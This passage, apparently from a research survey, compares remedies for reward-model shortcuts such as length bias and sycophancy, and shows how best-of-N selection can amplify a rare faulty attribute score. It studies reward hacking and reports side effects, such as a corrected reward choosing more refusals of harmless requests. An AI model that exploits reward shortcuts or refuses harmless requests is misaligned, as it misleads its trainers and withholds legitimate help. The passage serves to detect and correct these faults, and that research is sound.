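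Selection can also test attribute scores, but agreement between two models is weak evidence that the scores are sound. Go and colleagues compared two compositional preference models under selection, and their scores stayed close, but both models use the same prompted language model to score the same features. If its helpfulness score is higher for padded responses, selection will favor those responses and both models will give them high scores. A separate judge, such as Claude 2 in their other test, is a better check for a predictor shortcut.

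### Remedies during training

Balancing the preference data is the simplest way to keep a reward model from learning a length shortcut. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until, for any given difference in length, the longer response was preferred about as often as the shorter one.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Correlation with length before | Correlation with length after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
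| WebGPT | 61.5% | 52.6% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack | 70.0% | 61.9% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 80.0% | 73.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The correlation almost disappeared on WebGPT, but so did the model's ability to predict preferences. On RLCD, accuracy fell and the correlation hardly changed. Stack had the best outcome even though accuracy fell, so accuracy on preference pairs was a poor guide to the reward's usefulness there. A language model trained on the balanced reward wrote responses of 148 tokens instead of 257, and judges preferred them to those from standard training 57% of the time.

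Balancing also discards data, which is a particular problem for rare attributes. If humor differs in only 50 pairs and the funnier response is longer in 45 of them, balancing those pairs by length would leave 10.

ODIN, a method from 2024, instead trains one head to track length and another to predict preferences without it. Developers discard the length head before training a language model. According to the survey by Lamparth and colleagues, the original experiments reduced the quality head's correlation with length to nearly zero and produced better responses at the same length. Later attempts to reproduce the benefit were less successful, although one of them may have failed for unrelated reasons.

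A 2025 variant by Bu and colleagues keeps the length head and learns how much weight to give it on each prompt, much as ArmoRM's gate does for its attributes. GPT-4o preferred the resulting language model's responses in 37% of comparisons and those from standard training in 28%, with the rest tied. The average response shrank from 261 tokens to 228. This approach makes sense if some questions need long answers. However, the result comes from one training run and doesn't show whether the weight on length reflects a real preference or stands in for some other property of long responses.

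Joint training deals with named attributes more broadly. Zhang and colleagues, whose 2025 paper argues that preference training and attribute ratings are complementary, combined the two losses in one model with shared features:

$$L = L_{\text{preference}} + c\,L_{\text{attributes}},$$

where $c$ sets how much the attribute ratings count. Unlike ArmoRM's frozen backbone, the shared features can change in response to the attribute ratings. Training both together could preserve information about correctness that preference labels alone would not have made prominent. But the correctness head can still use length, as it can under attribute regression alone. And if only 0.5% of the rated responses are funny, humor will have little influence on the shared features unless developers give those ratings extra weight.

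Ye and colleagues proposed PRISM in 2025 to correct several shortcuts together. It adds a penalty based on kernels, functions that measure how similar two examples are, to discourage the reward from following known shortcut features. Lamparth and colleagues report that PRISM brought the correlations with three measured shortcuts close to zero on test data. Targeting several shortcuts together avoids correcting length while ignoring sycophancy, but the reward could still shift toward a feature outside the chosen set. To detect such a shift, developers would have to measure other features in the responses that an optimized model writes.

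*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* adds edited responses to the training data, as DynaCF and Bharadwaj and colleagues do, and also evaluates the reward by optimizing against it. A language model trained on the corrected reward had a length-controlled win rate of 59.9% on AlpacaEval, compared with 52.4% for the same model trained on the uncorrected reward. Best-of-N selection with the corrected reward chose refusals to harmless requests more often for every N, by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points. The increase is small and reported without margins of error, but a length measurement would miss this kind of side effect.

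*Patterning in Practice* changes how much each training pair counts. It uses susceptibilities, which estimate how a small change in the weight of some training data would affect the model's performance on a chosen test. It reweights the Skywork preference pairs based on these estimates to target performance on different parts of RM-Bench, then retrains a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B. Reweighting keeps the original text, so it avoids the artifacts that language models introduce when they rewrite responses.

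However, accuracy on RM-Bench's easy pairs for harmless requests fell by 44.1 ± 4.0 percentage points. In these pairs, the appropriate response is more elaborate than the inappropriate refusal. Lamparth and colleagues traced the drop to training pairs in which a long, helpful response is preferred to a short refusal. Reducing the weight of those pairs weakened the preference for length but also removed evidence that the model should answer harmless requests. The researchers add that they used RM-Bench both to define the target and to score the result, and that they did not optimize a language model against the new reward.

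Only joint training acts on a full set of named attribute heads. The ODIN variants split the reward into length and quality, and the other remedies act on a single overall reward. Developers could apply several of these remedies to individual heads, but would then have to check each one, because a correction that improves the overall reward could still leave humor or empathy scores that depend on length. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing reward bias and found none that measured both the true benefit and the effect on other shortcuts well enough to confirm that the bias had not moved elsewhere.

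### Rare attributes under selection

These experiments mostly measure length, confidence, sycophancy and refusals, so they provide little evidence about rare attributes. But optimization can make a fault in a rare attribute's score matter much more than it seems to on preference pairs.

Suppose a reward model's humor head gives a very high score to an odd phrase that appears in 0.5% of a language model's responses. If responses are independent, exactly one response contains the phrase in about 1% of test pairs. Even if the reward model ranked all of those pairs wrongly, its accuracy would fall by at most 1 percentage point. Now suppose a developer generates N responses to each prompt, and any response with the phrase scores higher than all those without it.

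| Responses per prompt | Share of selected responses with the phrase |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 16 | 7.7% |
| 64 | 27.4% |
| 256 | 72.3% |

With 64 candidates, selection makes the phrase 55 times as common. The increase would be smaller if the phrase tended to appear in several responses to the same prompt, because fewer prompts would then have a candidate containing it. Reinforcement learning could spread the phrase further by making the language model more likely to write it.

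Developers can detect this kind of fault with a fairly small experiment. The phrase would appear in two or three of 500 randomly chosen responses, but in about 137 of 500 responses that were each selected from 64 candidates. Developers could then set the humor weight to zero and select again from the same candidates to see whether the humor head was responsible. If the phrase remained common, another head must also favor it.

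The experiment is less useful for finding a rare attribute that the model undervalues. If the humor weight is close to zero and no other score favors jokes, funny responses will be about as rare after selection as before, whether or not people enjoy them.
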